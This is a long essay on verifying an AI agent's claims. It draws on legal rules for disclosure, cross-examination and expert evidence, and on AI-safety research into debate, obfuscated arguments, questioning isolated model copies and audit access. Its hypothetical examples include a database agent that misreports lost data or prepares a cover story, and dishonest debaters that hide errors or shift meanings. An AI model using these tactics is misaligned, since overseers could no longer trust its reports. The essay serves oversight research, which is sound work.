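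Pavli cited *United States v. Skilling* (2009) as the leading American case. Prosecutors had given Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, access to several hundred million electronic records. He argued that they had in effect suppressed favourable evidence by burying it. The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected the argument because the records were searchable and the prosecutors had supplied indexes and a set of documents they considered important to either side. The court left open the possibility that padding a file to frustrate the defence could breach the *Brady* duty.

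Britain has also been reconsidering its rules, which the barrister Jonathan Fisher reviewed for the government in *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025). He rejected giving the defence all of the prosecution's unfiltered data (the "keys to the warehouse") as unfair and inefficient, according to *Disclosure in the digital age* by the law firm Peters & Peters. For the most complex cases, he proposed a negotiation instead. The prosecution would describe in detail how its search software is set up. The defence would set out the issues for trial, suggest further categories of material, and say whether it agreed with the search methods. A judge would then settle any disagreements, including whether the defence should have access to the software. Fisher also wanted the official code of practice to say that nobody has to review every item by hand. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure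 Regime* (2026) accepted this recommendation in July, adding that technology does not replace professional judgment.

Pavli would open the data by default and Fisher would not, but both want the two sides to discuss the search early. Fisher's objections are weaker inside a company that owns the log and can have a second model search it cheaply. The operations manager could therefore give a critic the same search tools the agent has. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, could index the log by time, account and type of command. The Icelandic courts' objection that no list existed shouldn't apply here, because a program can produce one in minutes.

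The agent should also hand over the searches it ran and the number of results for each. If it searched only for "error" and "failed", it would have missed the entry "value truncated to column width", and the critic could add searches for "truncated", "dropped" and "skipped". The company should base the deadline on how long the search takes.

### Sampling and searching

Without a search tool, the manager might read a random sample. Suppose a later move produces another log of 1,000,000 entries, 20 of which show damage. She reads 1,000 entries, which takes about 83 minutes at five seconds each. Every damaging entry has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling in her sample, so she finds at least one with probability

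1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.02.

For a 95% chance of finding an entry that shows damage, she would have to read about 139,000 entries, which would take 24 working days. If she read 1,000 entries and found no damage, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3,000 entries in the whole log show damage. Sampling works much better for common faults. If 1% of the entries showed damage, reading 300 would give her a 95% chance of finding one.

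A critic that can search the whole log does not have to find all 20. If it points to ten of them, she can read those in under a minute and see that the move did damage, without having to trust the critic, as long as the log is genuine. If the critic finds nothing, she has to decide how much weight to give that result based on how often the critic finds planted faults. She can also sample the entries that its searches did not return, but by the same arithmetic this will reveal only faults that it misses in large numbers.

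### Debates that end in one small claim

Debate theory applies a similar idea to arguments, reducing a large claim to one small enough for the judge to check. Suppose the agent claims that none of the 1,000,000 entries shows damage. It splits this into two claims, one for each half of the log, and the critic chooses the half that it says contains damage. They repeat this with the chosen half. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, a single entry remains after 20 rounds, and the judge reads it. A critic that knows where one damaging entry is can always steer the debate to it. If the log contains no damage, the final entry is harmless whichever halves the critic chooses, and the agent wins.

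Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little the judge needs to read. They counted the total bits (ones or zeros) that she must inspect in the evidence and the debate transcript. In their main method, one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other either accepts them all or points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge checks only that step. For example, the agent could write a running count of damaged records, ending at zero. If the critic disputes the count at record 412,806, the judge looks at the count before that record, the record itself and the count after it.

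For a computation made of *s* elementary steps with two inputs each, the judge needs at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. She reads log₂(*s*) bits to learn which step the critic disputes, and three more for its result and its two inputs. That comes to 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The researchers also proved a minimum. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the evidence, she must read at least log₂(*n*) of them, or about 20 for a million bits, and choosing what to read at random lowers this minimum by no more than three.

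Their most general theorem covers PSPACE/poly, a very large class of problems that contains everything debate can settle efficiently in principle. For each of these problems, the number of bits the judge needs grows only in proportion to log(*n*). *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a related method for computations that involve chance. One debater states the probability of each next step, the other stops at a probability it disputes, and the judge settles only that dispute.

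These figures measure how much the judge reads and leave out the debaters' work. The transcript may be as long as the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find a wrong step if there is one. They list as open questions whether their result holds when the debaters have limited computing power and whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

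### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption about computing power matters because real critics may fail to find the wrong step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report finding this problem when they tested debate with people. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had almost no way to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution to it.

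*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a certain 1,000-digit number is prime. Its opponent runs a quick test and learns that the number is not prime, so some smaller number greater than 1 must divide it. The dishonest debater then splits its claim into many smaller ones, each that a certain range contains no divisors. At least one of these is false, but to identify it, the opponent would have to find out roughly where a divisor lies. No known method can do that for a well-chosen number of this size on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Questioning a copy of the dishonest debater would not help, because it doesn't know which claim is false either.

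A judge has no good rule for deciding a debate when the critic can't locate a flaw in a long argument. If she sides with the first debater, false arguments can win by being complicated. If she sides with a critic that merely says there is a flaw somewhere, critics can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. She could ask the debater to write out the argument in steps that a person can check, but according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that version can be too long for an AI to produce even when a version that another AI could check is quite short.

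The difficulty here is the length of the reasoning, not of the evidence. The 1,000-digit number fits on one page, and both debaters and the judge can see all of it. More access would not help them, whereas a critic with access to the log can have a program examine every entry. An overseer who hears that an argument is too complicated to check should therefore ask whether the reasoning or the evidence is too long, because a search tool may solve the second problem.

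### Estimating instead of locating

In the prover-estimator protocol, one debater, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to name the false part. The prover can then gain only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong. Suppose one of 100 parts is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can say 99% for every part. The prover can't gain by attacking any single estimate because it doesn't know which parts are true either, so its obfuscation no longer gives it an advantage.

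The protocol relies on a condition called stability: small errors in the estimates must not change the answer to the whole question. A claim that is true only if all 100 of its parts are true fails this condition, because the estimates of 99% are nearly right for each part while the whole claim is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further limits. The guarantee holds on average over a set of questions, not for each question. And although the estimator has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, which reply wins may depend on the strategy in a complicated way, which makes the estimator harder to train.

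Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol without those two limits. In their example, Alice argues that a research method is justified because most published papers on it support it, and says that two-thirds of them do. If most papers do not in fact support it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks a paper at random from the two-thirds she counts as supportive, the chance that she misdescribed it is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or a quarter. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the method, one mistake is enough to overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob points out that her argument is this fragile.

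The researchers measure fragility with a number *ρ*, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debaters split a claim *d* times in succession, a single run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least

1 / *ρ*ᵈ.

With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds of splitting, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. Repeating the debate 191 times would expose it with 95% probability, and a person would judge one small claim per run. If each split produced 99 parts, checking all of them would take 970,299 judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions can do much better than this debate method. In this example, such a protocol would need at least 58 judgments to be right 95% of the time.

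Their rule against fragile arguments also defeats some true claims. "No customer record is damaged" becomes false if any one of a million records is damaged, so its *ρ* is a million, and an honest agent that argued for it record by record would lose. The agent could instead claim that at most 1% of the records are damaged, which has a *ρ* of about 100. If that claim were false, roughly 300 random checks would expose it 95% of the time. But this gives the manager only the same protection as ordinary sampling, which would miss the 20 damaging entries. To find rare faults in a long record, the manager still depends on a critic that can search it.

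| Method | What it helps with | What the judge reads | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Long evidence | The sample | Faults being common |
| A critic with search tools | Long evidence | The entries it cites | The critic finding the faults |
| Pointing to one wrong step (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Both | One step | Debaters with unlimited computing power |
| Prover-estimator debate | Long reasoning | A small final claim | Small errors not changing the answer |
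| Random choice with a fragility rule (Li and colleagues) | Long reasoning | One small claim in each of many runs | The same, plus enough runs |

The hidden-story experiments described earlier were modest in scale and dealt with long evidence, so they do not show that a critic could find an error buried in a long chain of reasoning.

An overseer can use the idea of fragility without running a formal protocol. Suppose the agent defends its choice of database settings with an argument of 200 steps, all of which must be right. If each step independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance. Checking a few steps at random would probably find no errors. The overseer would do better to ask for several separate reasons, each sufficient on its own, or for a direct test, such as restoring a copy of the database and comparing it with the original.

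### How to tell that the judge is losing track

Unread citations are the easiest warning sign to measure. The company can record which cited entries the manager opens before she gives her verdict. It can also replace some citations in practice cases with entries that don't support the claim and count how many she notices. If she accepts a report with ten citations without opening any of them, she has relied on the agent's word just as she would with a summary.

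Judges may also start to favor the side that writes more, as they did in early trials of the training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. A company can test for this by giving two groups of judges the same practice case, but adding irrelevant material to one side's argument for only one group. Comparing the lengths of winning and losing arguments would be misleading, because a side with more real evidence also tends to write more.

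The third sign is a critic that keeps suspecting flaws it can't locate. The overseer should record these suspicions separately and not count them for either side, because their value depends on how often the critic also has them about sound arguments. Suppose one argument in five is flawed, and the critic reports an unlocated flaw in 40% of flawed practice arguments. If it also does so for 35% of sound ones, a report raises the probability of a flaw only from 20% to about 22%, and the overseer can largely ignore it. If it does so for only 5% of sound ones, a report raises the probability to about 67%, and she should refuse to accept the argument until the agent supplies one that is easier to check, even though nobody can show her the mistake.

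## Cross-examining an AI whose sources the judge cannot see

An overseer who can't open the evidence can still question the AI about it. If the database agent first reports that it compared every address and later that it compared a sample, she can tell without reading the log that one of the statements is false. If she asks about addresses and it answers about row counts, she can see that it avoided the question. She can also ask how it knows the addresses match. If it replies that it inferred this from the row counts, it never looked at an address. But a direct, consistent answer can still be false, so questioning works best on claims that are vague or improvised.

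### Questioning copies that can't confer

Barnes and colleagues turned to cross-examination because dishonest debaters kept evading scrutiny in looser debates about physics puzzles. Some pretended not to understand a question or answered it with another question. Even when the researchers limited debaters to one narrow claim at a time, the dishonest debater could still change what the claim meant.

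In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't, because the escaped air no longer displaces any. The debater defended each half of its argument with whichever meaning suited it. Its opponent had only 250 characters to explain the switch to a judge who didn't know the physics, and couldn't do so reliably.

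Cross-examination makes a debater commit to one meaning of a statement before it can tell which meaning it will need. The questioner picks one of the opponent's earlier statements and writes a question about it. In a debate between AI systems, the software then restores a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after making that statement, so the copy can't see which part of the argument has since come under attack. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. The questioner can put the same question to about ten copies, none of which sees the others' answers, and then quote an answer to the judge. The judge reads only the quoted exchanges, so the questioning takes little of her time.

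Suppose the questioner asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copies usually say it means the ice alone, the questioner attacks the step from displacement to overflowing. If they usually include the air, the questioner attacks the claim that displacement increases. If they disagree, the questioner quotes the conflicting answers. The dishonest debater can refuse to choose, but then it can't rely on the claim later, because its opponent can quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

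An overseer can try this with an ordinary language model by opening a separate session for each question and switching off any shared memory. Each session needs everything the agent had when it wrote the statement, because a model given only the finished report would have to guess what the report meant.

### Five copies and one vague claim

Suppose the database agent writes that it "preserved all customer data" and that the company can therefore safely switch off the old server. The first claim is true if "preserved" means that every row arrived, but that doesn't make it safe to switch off the server. It would be safe if "preserved" meant that every field is unchanged, but 3,000 addresses lost their endings.

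A critic asks five isolated copies of the agent which meaning it intended. If each copy independently picks the first meaning with probability *q*, then *k* copies all agree with probability

*q*ᵏ + (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

When the copies are equally likely to choose either meaning, five of them all agree only 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time. In the other 93.75% of cases, the critic can show the overseer a contradiction.

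Copies of one model often choose the same meaning. If each picks the first meaning 90% of the time, five copies all agree about 59% of the time, and the critic would need 29 copies for a 95% chance of a contradiction. If they all share a fixed meaning, they never contradict each other, but the critic then knows which claim to attack. If the agent meant rows, the critic points out that matching rows don't justify switching off a server. If it meant fields, the critic finds one shortened address and the administrator looks it up, so somebody still needs access to the database.

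### What the gain from PSPACE to NEXP means

Barnes and colleagues also had a proof that cross-examination extends what debate can settle in theory, from a class of problems called PSPACE to one called NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only as a polynomial, such as *n*², in the length *n* of the question. A typical example is working out who wins a board game of limited length, since the computer can try one line of play at a time and then reuse the memory. An ordinary debate is also a game of this kind, because the judge reads a transcript of limited length, so it can't settle anything beyond PSPACE.

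NEXP contains questions for which a "yes" may need an exponentially long proof. Suppose a machine has 100 switches, and a debater claims that every combination of switches can be assigned a safe speed without breaking certain rules. The proof is a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, far more than any judge could read. Without cross-examination, a dishonest debater could make up each entry when its opponent asked for it, choosing a value that caused no trouble at that point. Cross-examination puts the questions to isolated copies of the debater, which can't adjust their answers to one another, so they have to answer from a single table fixed in advance or risk contradicting each other. If that table breaks a rule, the opponent can ask for the few entries that show this, and the judge reads only those.

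The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also doesn't show how often real models would lead a judge to the right verdict.

### Isolated copies in doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, kept the isolated copies but dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with limited computing power.

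In the simplest version, as in the later method described above, the judge checks only the step the critic disputes. The first debater has to commit to its whole computation before the critic objects. With language models, a developer can get the same effect by deleting the debate's earlier messages from a model's context before questioning it, so that its answer can't depend on them.

Isolation also helps when a step depends on human judgment, which varies from person to person. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to decide whether one study has a clear flaw. It estimates that 75% of people would say yes. To continue, the debate needs a "yes" with 75% probability, and neither side should be able to choose the result. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number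 part, and a result of 0.75 or less counts as "yes". For example, 0.62 and 0.71 add to 1.33, which leaves 0.33, so the debate continues as if the study has a clear flaw. If one side's number is truly random, the other side can't steer the result as long as it picks its own number without seeing that one. If the critic thinks the 75% estimate is wrong, it stops the debate and the judge puts the question to real people.

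This version needs a limit on how far small errors can spread. If every estimated probability is wrong by at most a small amount *ε*, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *Kε*, for some number *K*. The amount of human judgment then depends on *K*² and not on the length of the computation, but it can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × log 100 judgments to settle the disputed step, which is about 20 million if the logarithm is natural. A practical version would need far fewer, and the theorem doesn't show how few would be enough.

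The method also requires reasoning that people could check in full given enough time, and it uses their judgment as the standard of correctness. If most people would misread the line "value truncated to column width", the method would reproduce their mistake.

### Experiments on questioning models

The theoretical case for questioning is stronger than the evidence that it helps in practice. Barnes and colleagues reported only that cross-examination seemed to help in their physics debates. They wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after ten minutes' reading, but did not report reaching that target. In the hidden-story experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could ask a lone adviser anything, yet many of their mistakes came from failing to extract the key evidence.

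Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a person's questions to a single AI justify accepting its claim. The person asks for one detail at a time and checks it. Each passed check adds evidence, one failed check ends the review, and the person rejects the claim if the agreed rounds run out before there is enough evidence. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the AI answers, so a question that only clarifies what the AI meant doesn't count. For example, if a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement chosen at random exposes the error at least one time in 20.

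Each further question makes the overseer more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose each question exposes a false claim 10% of the time, and a true claim passes each question 99% of the time. It takes 29 questions to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, and by then a true claim has only a 75% chance of passing them all. If each question exposed a false claim half the time, five would be enough, and a true claim would pass all five about 95% of the time. An overseer should therefore prefer a few searching questions to a long interrogation.

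Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest with only some pairs of models. With the other pairs, an overseer could not use the questioner's acceptance to judge whether an answer was right. The questioner did better in two tests in which the researchers told the other model to defend a wrong answer, rejecting most of those defences. An honest mistake may be harder to expose than an assigned lie, because the model believes the answer it is defending.

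No people took part in these simulations, but Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that did involve people. In an exploratory 2025 study of graduate admissions, people relied on AI advice more appropriately and made better decisions when they could deliberate with a language model. In a 2024 fact-checking study, a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept answers that were convincing and wrong. An overseer who asks "Why?" may get another such explanation. If she asks "Which line of the log shows this?", somebody can look up the line.

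A questioner also needs some idea of what to ask. The AI investigator in AuditBench usually missed the hidden behaviour when limited to ordinary conversation. Isolated copies of the agent don't solve this problem. They can clarify what the agent meant by "preserved", but they won't mention a third server unless somebody asks where else the data is stored.

### Consistent falsehoods and honest contradictions

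If the agent misread a tool's output, every copy restored from that point has the same misreading in its context. Five copies will then sincerely agree on something false. Their agreement is evidence that the agent has a settled view, but the overseer shouldn't count the copies as five independent witnesses. A lying agent can produce the same agreement by first writing its story into its notes, where every later copy can read it.

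An honest agent can also contradict itself. If one answer in 50 is a slip, the chance of at least one slip among ten copies is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues proposed, the questioner may choose which of about ten answers to show the judge, so it could make an honest agent look dishonest in about 18% of such rounds. Showing the judge all ten answers fixes this, because the judge can then tell a single slip from an even split.

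A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues warned that a debater could ask a question so obscure that even honest partners would probably answer it differently. The overseer can check whether a question has this problem by putting it to a few copies of a system she already trusts and seeing if they disagree too.

Training debaters under these rules could also cause trouble. Each debater would gain by being unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates have to make the same move but can't secretly agree on it. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, so debaters might keep changing strategy during training instead of settling on honesty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a correct verdict does not control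 what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

### When the defence could not question a witness

Courts often have to decide whether to rely on a statement from a witness the defence never questioned. Article 6 gives accused people the right to examine the witnesses against them, but some die, disappear or refuse to testify.

*Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned two such convictions. A patient accused Imad Al-Khawaja, a doctor, of indecent assault, and died before the trial. The jury heard her statement to the police. Two of her friends testified that she had told them about the assault soon afterwards, and a second patient, whom the defence questioned, gave a very similar account. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. In Ali Tahery's case, the only person who said he saw Tahery stab the victim was too frightened to testify. Nothing comparable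 supported the witness's statement, and the Court found a violation.

The Court asked whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, whether the statement was the sole or decisive evidence, and whether safeguards made up for the lack of questioning. In earlier judgments, it had treated a conviction based solely or decisively on an untested statement as unfair, but after 2011 such a trial could be fair if the safeguards were strong enough.

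In *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015), two women robbed in their flat had returned to Latvia and refused to testify. The Court accepted that the German judges had a good reason for going ahead without them. But it found a violation because the authorities had questioned the women before they left and had not given a defence lawyer the chance to do so. According to *Les déclarations non vérifiées de témoins au regard du procès équitable* (2016), a chamber of the Court had first found no violation by five votes to two, and the Grand Chamber then found one by nine votes to eight. The Grand Chamber also held that the lack of a good reason for a witness's absence counts heavily against a trial but doesn't by itself make it unfair, and that the more weight a statement carries, the stronger the safeguards must be.

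A statement can be decisive even when there is other evidence in the file. In a ruling available on Lexploria, the national court had also relied on a tenancy agreement and a police report about who owned a house. The European Court still thought that the absent witnesses' statements had probably determined the outcome. An AI's report can have the same weakness if a dozen background details have been verified but the claim that matters has not.

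In *Anna Maria Ciccone c. Italie* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Italian appeal judges had overturned Ciccone's acquittal and convicted her after interpreting experts' decisive oral statements differently from the trial court, without questioning the experts themselves. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre (2025) notes that the Court counted experts as witnesses, especially where their oral statements explain or add to a written report. Similarly, a second overseer who interprets an AI's answer differently from the first should put the question to the AI again before reversing the first overseer's decision.

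The other case depended on a witness's credibility. The European Court of Human Rights describes it in *Overturning an acquittal without hearing the decisive witness* (2026). A suspect in a killing in Rotterdam at first stayed silent, and accused two other men only after he had read the case file. Defence lawyers had questioned him, but the appeal judges who convicted the two men never heard him in person, despite serious doubts about his credibility. The Court unanimously found a violation. The case also shows why Barnes and colleagues restore copies from an earlier moment, since a witness who has read the file can fit his story to it.

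*Lacote v. Belgium* (2026) had the opposite outcome. Lacote stood trial for the 1996 murder of a British man who had given him money to invest. He asked the trial court to call 29 witnesses. It refused nine, including two men who had lent the victim money, saying only that their testimony clearly couldn't help to establish the truth. Informatie over justitie in België's *Wanneer mag de rechter een cruciale getuige weigeren?* (2026) ("When may a judge refuse a crucial witness?"), an AI-written summary on a legal blog, reports that the European Court found no violation by five votes to two. The majority would have preferred specific reasons for the refusal, but thought the lenders' statements were not decisive because they concerned money and motive, while other evidence showed that Lacote had bought a pistol on the day of the murder and that his phone was near the scene. The two dissenting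 judges considered the financial dealings central to the motive. Whether a statement is decisive therefore depends partly on whether the judge considers motive separately or as part of the whole case.

### Proposed Rule 707

American rule-makers have considered judging machine evidence by whether its method is reliable instead of whether anyone questioned the witness. As quoted by Law360, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness. If a human giving the same evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702, the standard for experts, the machine's output would have to satisfy it too. The output would need to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

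The rule is not in force. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee planned to hold a small conference on the draft that fall.

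The US Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covers machine-generated evidence, and the American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant. Taff-Rice (2026), *You can't cross examine a machine*, describes an objection more relevant to AI oversight. Lawyers for Civil Justice doubted that anyone could show an AI's output to be reliable without an expert to explain the system. Federal magistrate judges thought a reliability rule premature and would have required parties only to disclose that AI had produced the evidence. Taff-Rice replied that a judge who knows a machine produced the evidence still doesn't know whether to trust it.

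Her title is true of a program that outputs only a score. A language model can answer questions, but its account of its own reasoning can be incomplete, as the tests with planted hints showed. An overseer can therefore cross-examine an AI to find out what it is claiming, but should use the AI's error rate in similar cases with known answers to decide how far to believe it.

### A rule for claims nobody can check at the source

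Overseers can adapt the European test to an AI's claim when nobody can examine the claim's source. Suppose, in a later database move, the agent leaves out 40 customer records and reports that they were already unreadable on the old server's disk. A technician replaces and destroys the disk the next morning, so nobody can test the claim directly.

| The court's question | The overseer's version | The 40 records |
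|---|---|---|
| Was there a good reason for the absence? | Why can't anyone examine the source, and did the AI have a part in that? | The technician had booked the replacement a month earlier, and the agent had no say in it |
| Was the statement sole or decisive evidence? | Would she decide differently if she ignored every claim she can't test? | Yes: only the agent's statement suggests that it didn't lose the records itself |
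| Were there enough counterbalancing safeguards? | What supports the claim that the AI didn't produce? | Perhaps the technician's own notes on the disk |

In the second step, she should set aside all the untestable claims together, not one at a time.

The third step depends on how sure she needs to be. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the disk was faulty, and wants to be 95% sure before she lets the agent run the next move unsupervised. The odds have to rise from 7:3 to 19:1, so she needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose five copies would agree about the disk 90% of the time if they were truthful and 50% of the time if they were repeating a prepared story. Their agreement wouldn't be enough, because it is only 1.8 times as likely if the claim is true. A note that the technician wrote before the move, recording read errors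 on that disk, could be enough. If the overseer expects to find such a note for 60% of faulty disks and 5% of sound ones, it is 12 times as likely if the claim is true.

If there is no such note, the company may still have a saved copy of the agent's state from just after it tried to read the records and before it wrote anything about them. She can start several copies from that state and ask what happened when they tried to read the records, without mentioning the disk. If they describe a read error, with the same file and error message, this is better evidence than the report, because the agent had no reason yet to prepare an excuse. If they describe a successful read, their answers contradict the report.

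Until she has such support, she can choose a course that is safe whether or not the claim is true. She has the administrator restore the 40 records from an earlier backup and keeps the agent under supervision for the next move.

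## Giving auditors their own access to the system

Disclosure and questioning both leave an overseer relying on what an AI or its developer supplies. More reports drawn from the same source won't show whether that source is sound, so someone independent has to examine it.

### Reports without the raw data

The applicant in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) was a teacher whom Turkish courts had sentenced to six years and three months in prison for belonging to the organisation that the government blamed for the July 2016 coup attempt. The decisive evidence was his use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging application. Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained data from ByLock's server early in 2016 but did not give prosecutors the raw data until December. By then the authorities had used the data to arrest suspects, including Yalçınkaya.

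He received every ByLock report that the Turkish courts relied on, but they did not answer his requests for the raw data and for an independent examination of it. Phone and internet records from other sources confirmed that he had connected to ByLock, and the European Court of Human Rights saw no reason to doubt this. But the Turkish courts also relied on the claim that only members of the organisation used ByLock. Connection records could not be used to test that claim, and for about two years anyone could have downloaded the application from public sites.

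The European Court accepted that there may have been good reasons to withhold the raw data, and that a court need not order an expert examination just because a party wants one. But it found a violation because the Turkish courts had done too little to make up for the restriction. They never told Yalçınkaya why he could not have the data or who had decided this. An expert called by the appeal court looked only at reports and records already in the file. The authorities had taken precautions to preserve the data from the day prosecutors received it, but Yalçınkaya was worried about the months before that. The appeal court asked for his decrypted messages but gave judgment before they arrived. The European Court said that judges must subject evidence to "the most searching scrutiny" when the defence cannot test it itself.

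Suppose the developer of the database agent tells customers that in 10,000 past moves the agent reported 99% of the faults. A longer report would not show whether the developer left out some bad moves before counting. An outside auditor needs independent access because the developer processed the evidence before anyone else saw it. She also needs it when the records don't cover her question, such as how the agent behaves on a type of database it has never moved. If genuine records exist and the only worry is that the developer left some out, better disclosure is cheaper and less intrusive than independent access.

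### Experts with unequal standing

Access does not help much if nobody gives the auditor's findings proper weight. In *Bönisch v. Austria* (1985), Austria's Federal Food Control Institute tested smoked meat from a Vienna firm for benzopyrene, which causes cancer, and found 2.7 and 3.0 parts per billion, above the permitted maximum of 1. As Austrian law required, the inspectors had left the firm counter-samples from the same pieces of meat. A veterinary university tested those and found only 0.75 and 0.12.

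The institute's director had written the report that led to the prosecution, and the trial court then appointed him as its neutral expert. He could attend the whole hearing, question the accused and comment on other people's evidence. The university's expert appeared as an ordinary witness for the defence. He had to wait outside until the court called him, answered questions from the judge and the director, and then sat in the public gallery. The trial court preferred the director's figures and convicted Bönisch. The European Court unanimously found a breach of equality of arms, without deciding which laboratory was right.

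If an auditor finds that the database agent leaves out 8% of faults and the developer's evaluators report 1%, the overseer should treat the evaluators as one side's experts and let each team question the other's method. The Austrian counter-samples are also worth copying. A third party could keep a sealed copy of the model version under audit, so that both teams test the same version and the developer cannot dismiss a bad result by saying the model has since been updated.

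### Varying access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much difference access makes. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied its access to the model, its data (the number of queries) and its computing power (the size of its network). At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and later levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

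| Task | Models audited | What the auditor had to work out | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | How far average predictions for two groups differed | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Whether the developer had passed off the model's response to another input | Deeper access |
| Lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Whether a reply was a lie | The hidden layer nearest the output |

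In the fairness task, the gap between groups is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was fairly large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, and the auditor can already see those answers. So an auditor who suspects that a benefits model treats two districts differently mainly needs permission to submit many applications. If the model approves about half of them, she needs about 770 from each district to measure the gap to within five percentage points.

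For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The auditor gives each reply a suspicion score. If someone picks one lie and one honest reply at random, the AUROC is the probability that the lie has the higher score, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = P(*s*_lie > *s*_honest) + ½ P(*s*_lie = *s*_honest).

A perfect auditor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. If an auditor gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75.

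### Answers to a different question

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer received a query, ran the model on a different input and reported that response as the answer. The developer chose the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. An auditor who saw only the answer did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of how many queries it made or how large its network was. A "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it, so this is an example of the limit described earlier, that no rule can distinguish between cases that produce identical observations.

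Seeing the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, while the last hidden layer added 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer helps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to large models.

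Black-box auditors are also better placed than the result suggests, because the simulated auditor judged each response separately and had no other source for the true answer. A real auditor could send the same queries through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers. If the developer substitutes 5% of the answers it gives auditors and the model otherwise answers consistently, 59 such comparisons have a 95% chance of exposing at least one substitution. It would be better still for the auditor to run her own copy of the model, because the developer could not then substitute any answers.

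### Familiar lies and new ones

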